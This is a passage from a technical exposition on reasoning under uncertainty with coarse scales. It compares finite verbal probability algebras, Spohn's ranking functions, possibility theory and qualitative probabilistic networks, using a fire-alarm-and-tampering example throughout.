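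The algebras worked slightly better for predicting effects from causes than for inferring causes from effects. Some correctly rated an alarm as more probable than smoke when somebody has tampered with the device. Such predictions need reasoning by cases but not Bayes' theorem, so they involve fewer divisions.

The experiment covers every algebra with eight grades but not every way of assigning grades to the network, and the assignment it uses is questionable. Fire has grade 6, so "no fire" gets grade 3, which makes it less probable than "smoke, given fire" at grade 2. The real probabilities are 0.99 for "no fire" and 0.9 for "smoke, given fire", so the order is wrong before any evidence comes in. Moving fire down to grade 7 would correct the order but would give the prior the grade that produces the widest ranges.

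The team tried other assignments unsystematically and got much the same results. Six intermediate grades for each of the eight entries give about 1.7 million assignments, few enough for a modern computer to test them all in each of the 32 algebras.

### How far the result depends on the axioms

Xiang and colleagues conjectured that no finite scale can support a useful system for reasoning under uncertainty, but their proofs and experiment cover only finite, totally ordered scales that satisfy Aleliunas's axioms. They attributed the problems they found to finiteness because they considered the axioms necessary for any general account of uncertain inference and didn't think total order was the cause. They defended the axioms only briefly, so it makes sense to relax the axioms one at a time.

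One axiom stops the product of two possible grades from being "impossible". Without it, there are 64 tables for eight grades instead of 32, by Mayor and Torrens's count. In one of the new tables, only "certain" and "impossible" are idempotent, and every division has a single answer unless the dividend is "impossible". But fire has grade 6, and multiplying by grade 2 for smoke and grade 2 again for the alarm gives grade 8, "impossible". The program would rule out a fire with smoke and an alarm in advance, and couldn't recover if one happened. According to Aleliunas, dropping this axiom doesn't affect the Tar-Pit theorem either.

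The axioms also require every division to have an exact answer. Esteva and colleagues explain that, for finite scales, this is equivalent to requiring that changing one factor by a single grade never changes the product by more than one grade. They give a four-grade table that breaks this rule. In the verbal terms used here, "likely" times "likely" is "likely", but "unlikely" times either "likely" or "unlikely" is "impossible". No grade multiplied by "likely" gives "unlikely", so "unlikely" divided by "likely" has no answer.

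Fuzzy logicians define division as the largest grade whose product with the divisor doesn't exceed the dividend, which always gives exactly one grade. But in the algebra where all eight grades are idempotent, "smoke and fire", "smoke and no fire" and "smoke" all have grade 6, so after smoke both fire and no fire get grade 1. This is a contradiction if grade 1 means "certain". It makes sense if grade 1 means only "fully possible", but then the grade of a proposition no longer determines the grade of its negation, so the scale no longer has an inverse.

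Total order is the easiest condition to question, since Xiang's team wanted it mainly so that a program could choose between diagnoses. In *Decision Making for Symbolic Probability*, Giang and Sandilya (2012) develop a decision theory for Darwiche and Ginsberg's symbolic scales, whose values can be partially ordered. They show that if preferences between actions meet several intuitive conditions, a utility function defined on pairs of values can represent them. So a partial order doesn't rule out a systematic theory of choice. But it doesn't fix the problem with division on a scale with few grades, because two evidence probabilities that share a grade still can't lead to different posteriors.

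Darwiche and Ginsberg's scales also differ from Aleliunas's in how their values are ordered. According to *Plausibility Measures* (2013), the values start in no particular order, and the order is derived from "plus". One value is at most as high as another if adding something to the first gives the second. Such a scale doesn't have to simulate addition with inverses and divisions, the step where the probability of smoke went wrong.

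### Verbal scales without Bayes' theorem

Some working systems use a short list of words and no division. Bonissone and Decker (2013), in *Selecting Uncertainty Calculi and Granularity*, assign each word a range of probabilities that fades out gradually at its edges. On their five-word scale, "likely" fully covers 0.75 to 1 and fades out at 0.65, while "maybe" covers 0.4 to 0.6 and fades out at 0.3 and 0.7. For their longer scales, they adapted the ranges from psychological experiments on how people use such words. To combine two words, a program multiplies their ranges and picks the word whose range is closest to the result.

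They also questioned whether multiplication is the right operation. If 30 per cent of the students at a college are engineers and 80 per cent are men, between 10 and 30 per cent are both. The lower figure, 0.3 + 0.8 − 1, is correct if the two groups overlap as little as possible, and the upper figure, the smaller of the two percentages, is correct if they overlap as much as possible. Multiplication gives 24 per cent, which is correct if the two are independent. On an evenly spaced scale, the lowest estimate corresponds to counting steps and the highest to taking the less probable grade, so the two kinds of stretch in a legal algebra lie on either side of multiplication.

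Bonissone and Decker tried nine operations, ranging from the lowest estimate to the highest, on scales of 5, 9 and 13 words. With five words, the nine operations produced only three different tables. With nine words, three operations were still enough if a user accepted slightly different results in up to 15.5 per cent of entries, while thirteen words required five operations. They doubted that anyone could use more than nine grades consistently, so in practice the choice is among three operations, and the exact formula matters little.

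Rounding to the nearest word also introduces errors. Squaring the range for "likely" gives roughly 0.56 to 1, which is closer to "likely" than to "maybe" and so rounds back to "likely". Repeating this step rates seven likely claims as still likely together. Rounding after each step can also make the answer depend on the order of the steps. On a scale of tenths, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 comes to 0.6 when the first step is 0.9 × 0.9, but 0.5 when it is 0.9 × 0.7.

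Despite such errors, systems with verbal grades have performed well in medicine. *Renoir, Pneumon-IA and Terap-IA* (Godo, López de Mántaras and colleagues, 2001) describes three rule-based systems in which an expert attaches a grade directly to a conclusion. For example, an expert might write a rule that if a patient can take penicillin and is severely ill, then giving ampicillin is "almost impossible". The program uses a table to combine the grades of a rule's conditions.

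Renoir diagnoses rheumatic diseases with 1,058 rules. Several of its parts use the same nine-grade scale, from "impossible" to "definite". Its diagnoses matched the records of 32 hospital patients 75 per cent of the time. In a double-blind trial with 81 cases from five hospitals, a statistical grouping of the results placed it close to the best of 12 physicians.

Pneumon-IA uses eight verbal labels to grade how likely each of 22 organisms is to have caused a patient's pneumonia. The researchers tested it on the records of 76 patients. The true cause was unknown in most cases, so they compared its grades with those of five specialists who hadn't worked on it. To measure the differences, they had to convert the labels into numbers. Pneumon-IA differed less from some of the specialists than those specialists differed from each other, and it was much closer to the best specialist than to the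 worst.

These systems count against the conjecture if it means that finite verbal scales can't support any useful reasoning under uncertainty. They are weaker evidence about Bayesian reasoning, because the expert who wrote the rules has already worked out the step from effects to causes. A rule that infers a fire from an alarm has a fixed grade, which suits a building with a certain amount of vandalism and may be wrong for another. Such rules don't produce explaining away either, so someone has to write a separate rule that smoke makes tampering less credible.

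Xiang's team returned to numerical probabilities. Xiang (1992), in *Multiply sectioned Bayesian belief networks for large knowledge-based systems*, repeats the conclusion about finite scales and takes it as a reason to use infinite ones, including ordinary probability. After testing Bayesian networks in a pilot program, QUALICON, the team built PAINULIM, which diagnoses patients with painful or weak arms using a network of 83 variables. Xiang, Pant and colleagues report in *Multiply Sectioned Bayesian Networks For Neuromuscular Diagnosis* that the network needed 6,795 probabilities, which two of the team's physicians supplied from their own judgement and the medical literature. The team finished the program in less than a year, and it performed well in a preliminary evaluation with 76 patients.

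## Orders of magnitude: ranking functions and possibility theory

Short verbal scales run out of grades at the bottom, and dividing one grade by another often has several possible answers. A scale of whole numbers, with larger numbers for less likely things, avoids both problems because it has no last grade and replaces division with subtraction, which always gives a single answer. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2013), in *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning*, uses such a scale to grade disbelief. He calls the grades ranks, and computer scientists call the system the kappa calculus, after the Greek letter κ that stands for a rank.

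### Grading disbelief

Spohn wanted to describe plain belief, such as the belief that the building is not on fire. Plain belief can't be probability 1, because a proposition with probability 1 keeps that probability whatever evidence arrives, and people change their minds. It also can't be a high probability, such as 0.9 or more, because someone who believes A and believes B normally believes "A and B", whose probability can be below 0.9 even when A and B each have a probability of at least 0.9.

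A ranking function gives every possible world a whole number, and at least one world must get 0. Rank 0 means "not disbelieved", and higher ranks mean firmer disbelief. A proposition takes the lowest rank of any world in which it is true. Three rules follow:

- **Or:** κ(A or B) is the smaller of κ(A) and κ(B).
- **And:** κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B | A).
- **Conditioning:** κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A).

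Someone believes A if "not A" has a rank above 0, and that rank is the degree of the belief. A and "not A" can't both have positive ranks, because one of them contains a world with rank 0. If both have rank 0, the person is undecided. A rank of 0 for A therefore doesn't determine the rank of "not A", so the scale lacks the inverse that Aleliunas required.

Beliefs of this sort combine as Spohn wanted. If "not A" and "not B" both have positive ranks, so does "not A or not B", which is the denial of "A and B". Bayes' theorem keeps its form, with plus and minus in place of multiplication and division:

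κ(H | E) = κ(H) + κ(E | H) − κ(E),

where κ(E) is the smaller of κ(H) + κ(E | H) and κ(not H) + κ(E | not H).

### Ranks as powers of a small number

The rules make sense if rank k stands for a probability of about ε^k, where ε is a small positive number. Multiplying powers of ε adds their exponents, and dividing them subtracts the exponents. The sum of ε² and ε³ is very close to ε², so the exponent of a sum is approximately the smaller of the two exponents.

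Goldszmidt and Pearl (2013), in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, treat each probability as a polynomial in ε and take the lowest power as its rank. For example, 3ε² + 5ε³ has rank 2. The coefficients 3 and 5 stop mattering as ε approaches zero, and the ranking and probability calculi agree exactly only in that limit. Spohn proved a version of this for infinitesimal ε, showing that on a finite set of worlds, every ranking function matches some probability measure with infinitesimal values.

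Few people know what they would mean by an infinitesimal probability. Wilson (2013), in *An Order of Magnitude Calculus*, suggests thinking of an event whose probability is small but unknown, calling that probability ε, and using it as a unit. Then ε² is the probability that two independent events of this kind both happen. "A is more probable than B" means that A is more probable than B whenever ε is small enough. This gives ranks a clear meaning but leaves open how small ε must be for a particular building.

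Anyone who wants to compare ranks with ordinary probabilities has to choose an actual value for ε. Darwiche and Goldszmidt (2013), in *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*, give a probability p the rank k for which

ε^(k+1) < p ≤ ε^k.

Under Darwiche and Goldszmidt's rule with ε = 0.1, probabilities above 0.1 have rank 0, those above 0.01 and up to 0.1 have rank 1, and so on. Henrion and colleagues assign boundary values to the lower rank, so exactly 0.01 has rank 1 instead of 2. The difference matters in practice because people who make up probabilities like round numbers. Darwiche and Goldszmidt's rule is safer because it assigns rank 0 to an event with probability 1, whereas the other rule gives such an event no rank from 0 upwards.

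At a fixed ε, the rules can give the wrong rank. With ε = 0.1, a probability of 0.3 has rank 0, so the rules give two independent events of probability 0.3 a joint rank of 0. Their joint probability is 0.09, which has rank 1. Two exclusive events of probability 0.06 each have rank 1, so the rules give rank 1 to the event that one or the other occurs. Its probability is 0.12, which has rank 0.

### The fire alarm network in ranks

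With ε = 0.1, the network's tables become:

| Entry | Probability | Rank if true | Rank if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.01 | 2 | 0 |
| Tampering | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| Smoke, given fire | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Smoke, given no fire | 0.01 | 2 | 0 |
| Alarm, given fire and tampering | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm, given fire only | 0.99 | 0 | 2 |
| Alarm, given tampering only | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm, given neither | 0.0001 | 4 | 0 |

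Suppose the caretaker sees smoke. "Fire and smoke" has rank 2 + 0 = 2, and "no fire and smoke" has rank 0 + 2 = 2. Smoke also has rank 2, and subtracting this from each gives both fire and no fire a rank of 0 given smoke. She is therefore undecided, which is consistent with a probability of 0.48.

If she hears the alarm instead, there are four cases to rank. The last column adds the rank of smoke.

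| Case | Case and alarm | Case, alarm and smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and tampering | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 3 |
| Fire only | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Tampering only | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 + 0 + 4 = 4 | 6 |
| Lowest | 1 | 2 |

After the alarm alone, fire has rank 2 − 1 = 1, so she disbelieves it to degree 1. With smoke as well, the lowest-ranked case without a fire has rank 3 and the lowest-ranked case with one has rank 2, so she now believes to degree 1 that there is a fire.

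| Evidence | P(fire) | Fire in ranks | P(tampering) | Tampering in ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | Disbelieved, 2 | 0.02 | Disbelieved, 1 |
| Smoke | 0.48 | Undecided | 0.02 | Disbelieved, 1 |
| Alarm | 0.37 | Disbelieved, 1 | 0.63 | Believed, 1 |
| Alarm, no smoke | 0.06 | Disbelieved, 2 | 0.94 | Believed, 2 |
| Smoke and alarm | 0.98 | Believed, 1 | 0.03 | Disbelieved, 1 |

This is much better than the results from any of the eight-grade algebras. The two clues together establish a fire that neither establishes alone, and the smoke explains away the tampering.

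Given the alarm, fire is disbelieved to degree 1, which should mean a probability of at most 0.1, but its probability is 0.37. "Fire and alarm" has probability 0.0098 and "alarm" has probability 0.027, so their ranks of 2 and 1 are correct. The error comes from the last step, subtracting these ranks, because they differ by 1 even though the probabilities differ by a factor of less than three.

Under the rule of Henrion and colleagues, fire has rank 1, the same as tampering, and the alarm alone leaves her undecided about both. This is closer to the true probabilities of 0.37 and 0.63. But the rule also leaves her undecided about fire when the alarm sounds and there is no smoke, where the true probability is 0.06. Neither convention is right every time, and the choice between them changes what she believes.

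### Choosing epsilon

The value of ε matters even more. The next table repeats the calculation for fire with four values, always using Darwiche and Goldszmidt's boundaries.

| Evidence | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Disbelieved, 2 | Disbelieved, 2 | Disbelieved, 1 | Undecided |
| Smoke | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Alarm | Undecided | Disbelieved, 1 | Disbelieved, 1 | Undecided |
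| Smoke and alarm | Believed, 2 | Believed, 1 | Undecided | Undecided |

The smallest value of ε does worst, even though the calculi agree as ε tends to zero. With ε = 0.001, every probability of fire in the network's answers falls in rank 0, so the ranks agree perfectly with the numbers but do not distinguish between them. Darwiche and Goldszmidt describe this as a tension between agreeing with probability and keeping the information in it. With ε = 0.2, the ranks computed inside the network match the ranks of the true posteriors in every row. The car-diagnosis tests of Henrion and colleagues also favoured values of 0.1 to 0.2.

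An expert who gives ranks directly never has to name ε, but she still needs a consistent idea of how large one step is. If she puts fire at rank 3 instead of 2, smoke and the alarm together leave her undecided. *What I Disbelieve* (2026), a paper on measuring belief with ranks, also notes that a scale running through all the whole numbers to infinity is hard to learn and to apply.

### Doubtful evidence

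So far the caretaker has been sure of what she saw. Suppose instead that the alarm has sounded and a visitor thinks he may have smelled smoke. Goldszmidt and Pearl distinguish two ways to interpret such a report.

If the report means "all things considered, believe in smoke to degree 1", she sets that belief and keeps the relative ranks within the smoke worlds and within the no-smoke worlds unchanged. This is Spohn's own rule, and it corresponds to Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating probabilities on uncertain evidence. If the report means "this evidence alone supports smoke by one step", she shifts the smoke worlds by one step relative to the no-smoke worlds, whatever their initial ranks.

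After the alarm, the caretaker disbelieves smoke to degree 1. On the first reading, she ends up believing in smoke, and so in a fire, to degree 1. On the second, the report only cancels her disbelief in smoke and leaves her undecided about both smoke and fire.

The second reading suits a program that collects reports from several people, because the shifts are added together, so their order makes no difference. With Spohn's rule, the order can matter when the reports concern related propositions.

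Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Updating with belief functions, ordinal conditional functions and possibility measures*, raise a further objection to Spohn's rule. Suppose someone already believes to degree 3 that there is no smoke, and a report supports the same conclusion to degree 1. Spohn's rule lowers the belief to degree 1, although the report added nothing new. Dubois and Prade's alternative leaves a belief unchanged when the report supports it less strongly than the person already holds it. Spohn's rule is still correct if the report sums up all the evidence, including what the person already had.

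### Possibility theory, where "and" takes the minimum

Possibility theory grades propositions from 0, "impossible", to 1, "fully possible". The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the possibilities of A and B. As with ranks, a proposition and its negation can both have the top grade, which expresses ignorance. The certainty of A, called its necessity, is 1 minus the possibility of "not A".

According to a theorem in *An Ordinal View of Independence with Application to Plausible Reasoning* (2013), every qualitative possibility ordering agrees with some possibility measure, and no other functions into the interval from 0 to 1 agree with such orderings. Comparative probability has no such guarantee, because de Finetti's axioms permit orderings that no probability measure fits.

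Halpern describes two standard rules for conditioning in possibility theory. One divides the possibility of "A and B" by that of B, and is used when "and" is treated as multiplication. Dubois and Prade show that this version is the ranking calculus in different notation. If a proposition with rank k gets possibility e^(−k), the lowest rank becomes the highest possibility, and adding ranks becomes multiplying possibilities. Any base between 0 and 1 would work as well as 1/e.

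The other version uses only the order of the grades. The grade of "A and B" is the smaller of B's grade and the conditional grade of A given B. If "A and B" is less possible than B, the conditional grade is the grade of "A and B". Otherwise it is 1. Ayachi, Ben Amor and colleagues (2012), in *Compiling Possibilistic Networks*, study Bayesian networks built this way, in which a world's grade is the smallest of its table entries.

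To compare the versions on the fire network, turn each rank k into the possibility 0.1^k. Fire gets 0.01, tampering 0.1, smoke without a fire 0.01, an alarm with neither cause 0.0001, and the other causal entries 1. When both smoke and the alarm are present, the four cases come out as follows:

| Case, with alarm and smoke | Multiplying | Taking the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and tampering | 0.001 | 0.01 |
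| Fire only | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Tampering only | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Neither | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

Multiplication makes "fire only" ten times as possible as the most possible case without a fire, matching the one-step lead in the ranks. With the minimum, three cases tie, so fire and no fire are both fully possible, as are tampering and no tampering. Smoke alone already left fire tied with no fire, so the alarm adds nothing. The network therefore fails Xiang and colleagues' minimum test.

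Better-chosen grades wouldn't make weak clues add up under the minimum rule. Suppose fire has prior grade f, and two independent clues are fully possible with a fire but have grades s and t without one. After both clues, the rule compares f with the smaller of s and t, which is the same comparison the stronger clue would give on its own. Further clues change nothing unless one is stronger than all the others. Ranking functions instead compare the prior rank of fire with the sum of the clues' ranks without a fire, so enough weak clues will eventually outweigh the prior.

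Accumulating evidence requires a scale whose steps can be added. The caretaker has to be able to say that clues worth one step and two steps together outweigh a prior two steps down, and a bare ordering can't express this. Taking the minimum suits someone who knows only which of her grades is lower, because it requires less information, though it also supports fewer conclusions.

### Where ranks mislead

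Ranks add along a conjunction, but a disjunction takes the lowest rank among its parts. Suppose a boiler has stopped. The most likely cause is a worn pump, with probability 0.28, and there are twelve other possible causes with probability 0.06 each. With ε = 0.1, the pump has rank 0 and every other cause has rank 1, so "something other than the pump" also has rank 1. A caretaker who used these ranks would believe that the pump is at fault, although there is a 72 per cent chance that it isn't.

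The extreme case is a lottery with a million tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, which converts to rank 6. But a ranking function must give at least one world rank 0, and here every world has rank 6. Subtracting 6 from every rank fixes this, but then the agent no longer disbelieves, of each ticket, that it will win. Goldszmidt and Pearl accept that many small probabilities never add up to a strong argument, and regard this as a trade-off for beliefs that people can freely combine.

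Ranks also don't distinguish between probabilities above 0.1. Ten heads in a row have rank 0, the same as one head, although their probability of about 0.001 should give them rank 3. After smoke, "undecided" covers any probability of fire from 0.1 to 0.9, so it doesn't determine whether the $100 ticket is worth $30. Ranks do distinguish between the two engineers who disagreed about that ticket. The one with a prior of 0.001 starts with fire at rank 3 and still disbelieves it to degree 1 after seeing smoke, which agrees with his posterior of 0.08.

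Converting probabilities to ranks can reverse their order. *On Transformations between Probability and Spohnian Disbelief Functions* (Giang and Shenoy, 2013) gives an example with four outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.5185, 0.2308, 0.1538 and 0.0969. With ε = 0.2, their ranks are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The third and fourth outcomes together are more probable than the second (0.2507 against 0.2308), but their combined rank is 1, which makes them less plausible than the second, whose rank is 0.

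Their remedy assigns ranks without using ε. It goes down the list from the most probable outcome and raises the rank by one only after an outcome that is more probable than all the later ones combined. The four outcomes then get ranks 0, 1, 1 and 2, and a more probable event never has a higher rank than a less probable one. The procedure needs the probability of every outcome, so it can summarise a numerical model but can't help an expert who has no numbers.

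Ranks also conflict with the additivity axiom that de Finetti proposed for comparing events. Let a leak have rank 0, a break-in rank 1 and a fire rank 2. "A leak or a break-in" and "a leak or a fire" both have rank 0, although a break-in is more plausible than a fire. The shared leak hides this difference. Dubois and Fargier (2012) call this the drowning effect in *A Unified Framework for Order-of-Magnitude Confidence Relations*, and explain that one repair is to ignore what the two events share and compare only the rest.

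They also ask when a complete ordering can satisfy de Finetti's axioms and still treat smaller possibilities as negligible, so that an event more likely than each of two others is also more likely than the two combined. Apart from outcomes with no probability, ties can then occur only among the three least likely outcomes, and each outcome above those must be more likely than all the less likely ones combined. Probabilities are called big-stepped when this last condition holds for every outcome.

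*On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) explains why logicians care about big-stepped probabilities. In general, someone who believes everything with a probability above a half can believe A and believe B but not "A and B". This never happens with big-stepped probabilities, so plain belief and probability are compatible.

The condition is strict, but the fire network happens to meet it once the alarm has sounded. The four cases have probabilities of about 0.63, 0.363, 0.0037 and 0.0036, and each exceeds the sum of those after it. This is partly why ranks do well on this example, and they would do worse with the boiler's thirteen causes.

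### Chains and forks

Darwiche and Goldszmidt identified two network structures in which ranks and probabilities diverge. One is a chain, in which each variable influences only the next. In their example, each variable matches the one before it with probability 0.8, so with ε = 0.2 a mismatch has rank 1.

If the first variable is true, the second is true with probability 0.8, the third with probability 0.68, the fourth with 0.61 and the sixth with 0.54, and the probability keeps falling towards a half. In ranks, the most plausible way for any later variable to be false is for a single link to fail, which has rank 1 however long the chain is, so someone using ranks believes the hundredth variable is true as firmly as the second.

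The other arrangement is a fork, in which one cause has several independent effects, and someone observes some of the effects to predict another. Suppose the cause has a prior of 0.04 (rank 2), and each effect has probability 0.8 with the cause and 0.2 without it.

| Effects observed | P(cause) | P(next effect) | Next effect in ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.22 | Disbelieved, 1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | Disbelieved, 1 |
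| 2 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Undecided |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.64 | Believed, 1 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.75 | Believed, 1 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | Believed, 1 |

The probabilities rise smoothly towards 0.8, while the ranks move from disbelief to belief over two observations and then stop changing. Belief in the cause keeps growing by one step per observation, but belief in the next effect stays at strength 1 because the effect can fail even when the cause is present. If the cause starts at rank 5, the change comes later, with the tie at the fifth observation.

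The jump in the fork does little harm to someone who only wants to know which outcome is more likely. The error in the chain is more serious because it grows with the chain's length, so a program that reasons through many intermediate steps will be too confident at the end. Every path in the fire network is short, so the error matters less there.

### The cost of computing with ranks

Inference in a network is in general NP-hard for ranks, as it is for probabilities. The minimum-based networks of Ayachi and colleagues are also hard to query when several paths join the same variables. To avoid repeating most of the computation for each query, a program translates the network into logical formulas and compiles these into a circuit of maximum and minimum operations. Each query then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, which may be large.

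In Goldszmidt and Pearl's system, instead of tables the expert writes if-then rules with strengths, such as "if there is smoke, then there is a fire, with strength 1". A rule of strength δ requires the worlds that break it to rank more than δ above the most plausible worlds that obey it. Usually many ranking functions satisfy a set of rules, and the program chooses the one that gives every world the lowest rank the rules allow. It computes a priority for each rule, and a world's rank is one more than the highest priority among the rules it breaks.

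Finding the priorities for n rules takes on the order of n² log n satisfiability tests, not the exponentially many steps they had earlier conjectured. Each test checks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" makes a set of statements true together. A hundred rules need tens of thousands of tests. Once the priorities are known, each question needs only about log n tests, because the program can sort the rules by priority and search them by repeated halving.

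A satisfiability test can itself be hard, so they call the system semi-tractable. For Horn rules, which infer a single conclusion from a list of conditions that must all hold, each test is quick and the whole procedure takes polynomial time. Much of what experts write has this form, such as "if there is smoke and the alarm sounds, there is a fire".

The method is fast, but it does not accumulate evidence. Suppose one rule infers a fire from smoke and another infers it from the alarm. If both clues are present, a world without a fire breaks both rules, but its rank depends only on the rule with the higher priority. The belief in fire is therefore no firmer than the stronger rule alone would make it, as with the minimum in possibility theory. A rival method based on maximum entropy adds the priorities of all the broken rules, so rules that support the same conclusion reinforce each other, but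 computing its priorities is NP-hard even for Horn rules.

As a compromise, Goldszmidt and Pearl leave the rules unchanged and enter independent clues as shifts of belief, like the visitor's report of smoke. The shifts add together, and each requires only about log n tests. But the program needs the proposition the user is asking about before it processes the reports, and it must process them all again for the next question.

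## Building and running a network of signs

A ranking function requires a grade for every belief, and the caretaker's conclusions depended on how large she took one step to be. Many experts are sure only of the direction of an influence. A doctor may know that a disease makes a symptom more common without knowing by how much. A qualitative probabilistic network records only these directions. It keeps the diagram of a Bayesian network but replaces the probability tables with a sign on each arrow.

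### When an arrow gets a plus sign

"Tends to increase" is too vague a meaning for "+" to calculate with. Wellman (1987), in *Probabilistic Semantics for Qualitative Influences*, argued for a stricter one. For variables that are either true or false, A has a positive qualitative influence on B if

P(B | A, x) ≥ P(B | not A, x) for every state x of B's other parents.

A negative influence uses ≤ instead of ≥, and a zero influence uses =. Any other arrow gets "?". If B has several ordered values, such as low, medium and high, "+" means that raising A never lowers the probability of B reaching any given level.

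Because the inequality must hold for every state of the other parents, an engineer can mark an arrow "+" without knowing how likely those states are. The condition also lets people reason along a chain of arrows. According to Wellman, no weaker condition would allow this, given some basic requirements.

The condition is demanding, as the fire network shows:

| Arrow | Other parent | Probability of effect with the cause | Without the cause | Direction |
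|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire to smoke | (none) | 0.9 | 0.01 | + |
| Fire to alarm | Tampering | 0.5 | 0.85 | − |
| Fire to alarm | No tampering | 0.99 | 0.0001 | + |
| Tampering to alarm | Fire | 0.5 | 0.99 | − |
| Tampering to alarm | No fire | 0.85 | 0.0001 | + |

The arrow from fire to smoke is "+", but both arrows into the alarm are "?", because each cause makes an alarm less likely when the other is present. Tampering is so rare that a fire raises the overall chance of an alarm from 0.02 to 0.98, and a fire would still raise it in any building where the probability of tampering was below 0.74. The arrow from fire is "?" anyway, because a network of signs doesn't store how rare tampering is.

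A "?" can therefore mean that nobody knows the direction of an influence or, as here, that the engineer knows the direction and knows that it reverses. Renooij and van der Gaag, in *Exploiting Non-monotonic Influences in Qualitative Belief Networks*, object that the usual scheme treats both cases as a lack of information. They propose explicitly recording influences that reverse, known as non-monotonic influences, so that a program can sometimes recover a definite sign.

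To get definite signs everywhere, suppose the building has a different alarm, which tampering can set off but hardly ever disables. When fire and tampering occur together, it sounds with probability 0.995 instead of 0.5, and the rest of the table stays the same. Since 0.995 is above both 0.85 and 0.99, both arrows into the alarm are now "+".

### Additive and product synergy

The signs on the arrows don't show how two causes interact. Two further signs do, and Renooij, in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, an overview of the field, credits the second to Max Henrion and Marek Druzdzel. Causes A and B have a negative additive synergy on C if, for every state of C's other parents,

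P(C | both) + P(C | neither) ≤ P(C | A only) + P(C | B only).

This means A adds less to the probability of C when B is present. For the new alarm, the left side is 0.995 + 0.0001, or about 1, and the right side is 0.99 + 0.85 = 1.84, so the additive synergy is negative.

Product synergy compares products instead of sums. It is negative if

P(C | both) × P(C | neither) ≤ P(C | A only) × P(C | B only).

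For the alarm, the left side is about 0.0001 and the right side is 0.84. The product synergy is therefore negative too.

Rewriting the inequality as a comparison of ratios shows why it matters for evidence. Without tampering, an alarm is 9,900 times as probable with a fire as without one (0.99 against 0.0001), but with tampering it is only 1.17 times as probable (0.995 against 0.85). Someone who hears the alarm and then learns of tampering therefore loses most of her reason to believe in a fire. This effect is called explaining away, and the sign of the product synergy gives its direction.

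Additive synergy and product synergy can have different signs. Suppose an effect has probability 0.9 with both causes, 0.5 with either one alone and 0.2 with neither. The additive synergy is positive because 0.9 + 0.2 is greater than 0.5 + 0.5, but the product synergy is negative because 0.9 × 0.2 is less than 0.5 × 0.5.

Product synergy also has a separate sign for each value of the effect. When the new alarm stays silent, the products are 0.005 × 0.9999 = 0.0050 and 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015, so the sign is positive. Given a silent alarm, the probability of tampering is 0.010 if there is a fire and 0.003 if there isn't.

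A third cause that nobody has observed can upset the sign. Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, give an example in which A, B and a hidden cause X can each produce an effect:

| State of X | Both A and B | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Absent | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Unknown, with even chances | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

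In the first row, the product for "both" and "neither" is 0.594 and the other product is 0.64. In the second row they are 0 and 0.04. The synergy is therefore negative whether X is present or absent. But when X is unknown, the products are 0.297 and 0.25, so evidence for A raises belief in B. The sign reverses whenever the probability of X is between about 0.13 and 0.85.

Druzdzel and Henrion repaired the definition by requiring the inequality to hold for every probability distribution over the hidden cause. They express this as a condition on a matrix. For each pair of states i and j of X, the matrix contains

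P(C | both, i) × P(C | neither, j) − P(C | B only, i) × P(C | A only, j).

The synergy is negative if, for all non-negative weights on the states, multiplying each entry by the weights of its two states and adding the results gives a total of zero or less. This condition is provably necessary and sufficient for explaining away once the effect has been observed.

An expert without numbers can't compute the matrix, which limits the repair's use in a purely qualitative model. The noisy-OR avoids this problem because its synergy for an observed effect is negative regardless of the hidden causes. In the fire network, the alarm has only two parents, so the simple definition is enough.

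Additive synergy is useful when the evidence about the shared effect is indirect, as when the caretaker hears only a report that people are leaving the building. Druzdzel and Henrion show that explaining away still occurs after such a report if the additive synergy and the product synergy for an alarm that sounds are both negative, as they are here.

### Chaining and combining signs

A program that uses signs needs one rule for influences that follow each other and another for influences that run in parallel. Suppose A bears on C only through B. Splitting C into cases gives

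P(C | A) − P(C | not A) = [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] × [P(C | B) − P(C | not B)].

Wellman (1986), in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, had already used this argument to show that two positive influences in a row make a positive one. If both brackets are at least zero, so is their product. For example, hearing the new alarm raises the probability of fire by 0.37, and a fire raises the probability of smoke by 0.89, so hearing the alarm raises the probability of smoke by 0.33. Signs along a chain therefore multiply like the signs of ordinary numbers:

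| Chaining | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **−** | − | + | 0 | ? |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **?** | ? | ? | 0 | ? |

When influences reach the same variable by parallel paths, their signs add:

| Combining | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | ? | + | ? |
| **−** | ? | − | − | ? |
| **0** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **?** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Combining two definite signs produces a "?" only when one is "+" and the other is "−". Resolving this trade-off requires some idea of how strong each influence is. Combining a "?" with other signs never removes it, and chaining passes it on to every later variable unless a link has sign 0. One trade-off near the start of a large network can therefore leave much of the network without definite answers.

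### Reasoning against the arrows

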